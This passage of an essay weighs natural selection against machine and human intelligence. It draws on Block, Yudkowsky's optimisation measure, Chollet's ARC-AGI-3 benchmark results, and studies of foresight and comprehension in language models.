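Block thinks a machine built by people could still be intelligent. If it had its own ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. He admits he can't say exactly what sort of processing intelligence requires, but he is sure that looking up someone else's answer isn't enough.

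A cuckoo chick that pushes eggs out of a nest is a little like Block's machine, since the response was in place before the chick hatched. But no programmer devised that response, and the results of natural selection can't be credited to someone else's intelligence, because for most of its history there was nobody to credit. Block's argument therefore doesn't show that natural selection is unintelligent, but it does show why Schull's evidence can't settle the question, since anyone who accepts the argument will also want to know how the results came about.

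Language models are a mixed case. Some of their answers closely follow text that people wrote, but GPT-6 Astra solved open Erdős problems whose solutions nobody had written down.

### Doing more with fewer trials

Block's machine does not narrow down the possibilities for itself, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that doing so was the main task of intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they accepted that machines solve problems by generating possible solutions and testing them. But the number of possibilities usually grows exponentially, and a machine needs intelligence to keep its search from growing with it.

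They illustrated this with simple equations. Someone could solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 24 by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until reaching 7, but this would take much longer if the answer were 7.318. Someone who knows algebra subtracts 4x and 3 from both sides, divides by 3 and doesn't have to search. On this view, a long search means that the solver lacked some useful knowledge, and a solver with no such knowledge can only use blind trial and selection.

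The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put numbers on this in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He starts with how unlikely it would be to get such a good result by chance:

bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

If only one outcome in 2²⁰, or about a million, is as good as the actual one, the process has achieved 20 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky then divides this number by the resources used, because he thinks of intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains.

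The division matters a great deal. Take the search for a hidden string of 100 bits, with a score that counts the correct ones. Every method that finds the string achieves 100 bits, including a program that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ strings in order. The program that flips bits at random needs about 1,250 evaluations, so it gains 0.08 bits from each. A program that uses the fact that each bit counts separately can flip them one at a time and keep the flips that help. It finishes within 101 evaluations and gains about one bit from each. As a reader of *Optimization* pointed out, exhaustive search would usually be the best algorithm if nobody counted the evaluations.

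Yudkowsky concluded that evolution is stupid by human standards, because engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. He conceded that engineers couldn't yet build a butterfly.

His measure works best for comparing two methods on the same problem. Otherwise, the number of bits depends heavily on what one counts as a possible outcome. A Toyota Corolla is extremely improbable among arrangements of atoms, but not especially improbable among cars. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seems to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else. There is no natural way to list all the bodies a butterfly might have had, so nobody knows how many bits natural selection achieved in producing one.

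Resources are also hard to count. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a later essay in the same series, argues that something is a resource only if using it for one goal leaves less for another. The organisms that die in natural selection have no other use in that process, so its wastefulness matters only to someone who wants to use the same method.

Yudkowsky suggested instead considering how much earlier optimisation a system needed to get its results, which makes a big difference for language models. AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands of proposals, but its language model learned from the results of centuries of human trial and error, and there is no agreed way to include that in the total.

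An inefficient process can also be valuable because it is hard to fool. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a fast learner inside a slow one, much like Campbell's nested tests. A company's managers, for example, can learn quickly from forecasts, while bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful test that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts. Bankruptcy may be what removes companies whose managers have learned the wrong lessons, and someone who judged only by efficiency would overlook that.

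### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure of efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a program almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone says little about the program's intelligence. Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula is the average, over many tasks, of

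skill × difficulty of generalising from earlier experience ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Natural selection does very badly. For example, a population can evolve a dislike of a poisonous berry only after many of its members have eaten it, usually over many generations.

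In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of small video games to test how efficiently AI systems explore. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The score for each completed level is roughly

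(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 would score 1 per cent. In practice the foundation stops an attempt at five times the human number of actions, so a success at that limit would score 4 per cent. The designers also require that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels.

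When the games came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. With this kind of memory and its reasoning set to maximum, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

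Keeping earlier reasoning also helped an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with similar changes. A player who can't remember why a move failed may have to try it again, so better memory can make a search more efficient even if the guesses are no better. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have pointed out that Astra depended on OpenAI's own software for its top score. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result.

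These scores count only actions in the game, so a model that considers a thousand moves in its reasoning and makes one has used one action. Astra's 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for finishing. The score also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge or experience.

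That omission could be important, because recent models seem to have trained on many puzzles like those in Chollet's earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for such puzzles without being given it. ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore kept most of the games private and made them quite different from the public ones. Astra is clearly efficient at exploring unfamiliar games, but the results don't show how efficiently it acquired that ability. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence either, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

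### Looking ahead

Astra seems to have used fewer actions by working out what would happen before it moved. In its notes, it recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it write code, it wrote one program to predict how patrols in a maze would move and another to check its predictions against what it saw.

A chess player can give up a queen to win three moves later, but natural selection can't favour a harmful mutation because it will be useful later. Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 10 per cent, but either one alone lowers it by 5 per cent. Selection tends to remove the first mutation before the second appears, because its carriers leave fewer offspring. If the first mutation is rare, its share of the population will fall by more than 90 per cent in 50 generations, on average.

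Chance can sometimes carry a population across the valley, as Wright proposed. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on a personal blog, adds that noise can make evolution less short-sighted, because selection can't reliably remove variants that are only slightly worse. But such variants survive whether or not they lead to anything better. Learning is a more useful substitute for foresight. Dennett writes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that the Baldwin effect lets a species test nearby designs in advance through what its members learn. But the learners still have to do well now for their genes to spread.

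A process can have foresight and still work by trial and selection. A simple chess program looks ahead by trying moves in simulation, scoring the positions they lead to and choosing the move with the best prospects. If there were ten legal moves at each turn, looking five moves ahead would mean trying 100,000 sequences, nearly all of them bad. The program can try them in any order, without first estimating which are good, and still sacrifice its queen in the actual game when that leads to a win.

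The program has foresight because its model of chess makes imaginary trials nearly as informative as real ones. A system that works entirely by trial and selection can therefore have foresight if it runs some of its trials in a model of the world, as Dennett's Popperian creatures do. However, most of life is much harder to model than chess.

Language models can also learn to plan ahead without a separate search program, even though they produce only one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, its network already represented "rabbit" as a possible final word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

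Foresight is a poor test of intelligence in general, though it seems essential to planning. A chess program can look further ahead than most players but can do nothing else. People can recognise a face or see the point of a joke without foreseeing anything. Many trees drop their leaves as the days get shorter, before severe frost, because ancestors that did so left more offspring. This looks like foresight, but a tree can't use a weather forecast to change when it drops its leaves. A better test is whether a system can revise its expectations, which depends on how well it learns.

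### Understanding why something works

Dennett gave his fullest account of comprehension in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He argues that comprehension is made up of competences, rather than being an extra ingredient that some systems have on top of them. A person who understands locks can predict what a bent key will do, explain the mechanism to a child and repair a lock of a different make. Each of these is a competence, and someone can have one without the others. This extends his 1974 argument about intelligence to comprehension.

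He also thinks understanding comes in degrees. A small child who says her father is a doctor may know that he helps sick people, but not that he had to pass exams or that some people only pretend to be doctors. She partly understands her own sentence, and no single fact would complete her understanding.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch accepts that evolution and human thought both create knowledge through variation and selection. But he argues that evolution can't create explanations, which apply to cases that nobody has met. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad implies that it should be winter everywhere at once. Anyone who knows that the Earth's axis is tilted can work out that Australia has summer in December without going there. Deutsch thinks that people can create such explanations on any subject, and that a system either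 has this ability or lacks it.

People's actual explanations are less impressive. For the 1987 film *A Private Universe*, interviewers asked 23 Harvard students, graduates and staff about the seasons or the phases of the moon, and 21 of them got something wrong. A common mistake was to say that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the sun. Deutsch could reply that all of them were able to find a better explanation. That may be true, but it is much harder to test what someone could explain in principle than what they can explain now.

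Studies of language models have found both surprising failures and signs of real understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, found that models defined concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time but often failed to use them. GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. People who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow one, so an exam that measures understanding well in people may be a much poorer measure of it in a model.

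In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same general kind to predict the paths of planets, which it did very well. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets. Newton's law of gravity gives these forces in one short formula, but the network's answers implied strange formulas that changed from one set of planets to another. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the explanation that would let it apply the same knowledge to other problems.

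The Anthropic study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match how it had calculated the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

However, the same model did more than look up stored replies. When it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its network first represented Texas, then used that representation to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Block's machine has no such intermediate steps to change. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argued in 2025 that language models have several real forms of understanding, mixed with many shortcuts.

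These were all older or smaller models than Astra, and its success with unfamiliar games in 2026 is better evidence that a model can apply what it learns to new situations. Together, the studies fit Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees. But they also show that a language model's abilities to explain, predict and apply knowledge to new cases can differ from one another much more than a person's usually do. Deutsch's question, whether models can create good explanations on any subject, is still open.

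Whatever understanding a language model has, it doesn't come from an evolutionary loop around it, which only compares scores. Adding comprehension to the proposer doesn't always help either, as Smith found when instructions to explain and predict each result failed to improve a search in *The Little Scientist*. So a system that uses trial and selection can understand what it is doing even though the procedure itself understands nothing. The table judges each system as a whole:

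| System | Results | Efficiency | Foresight | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Outstanding, since it produced eyes, brains and people | Very poor, since it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms | None, because a later benefit can't help a variant spread now | None, because nothing in the process represents why a variant works |
| A cat in a puzzle box | Modest, since it learns to escape from particular boxes | Fairly good, since a few dozen trials can be enough | Little sign of any, because it can succeed by repeating what opened the door before | Very little, because it will also learn to lick itself to get out |
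| A language model in an evolutionary loop | Strong where a program can check the answers, as with AlphaEvolve's new method of multiplication | Good if one counts only proposals, much worse if one includes the model's training | Some, because the model can plan a change, although the loop uses only scores already obtained | Partial, and all in the model, because the loop uses scores and not reasons |
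| A language model trained by reinforcement learning | Strong in mathematics and programming, where it can practise on problems with known answers | Poor during training, which needs many attempts, but often good afterwards | Some, because it can learn to take steps that pay off only at the end of a solution | Partial, because it can apply skills to new problems but may not use a concept that it can explain |
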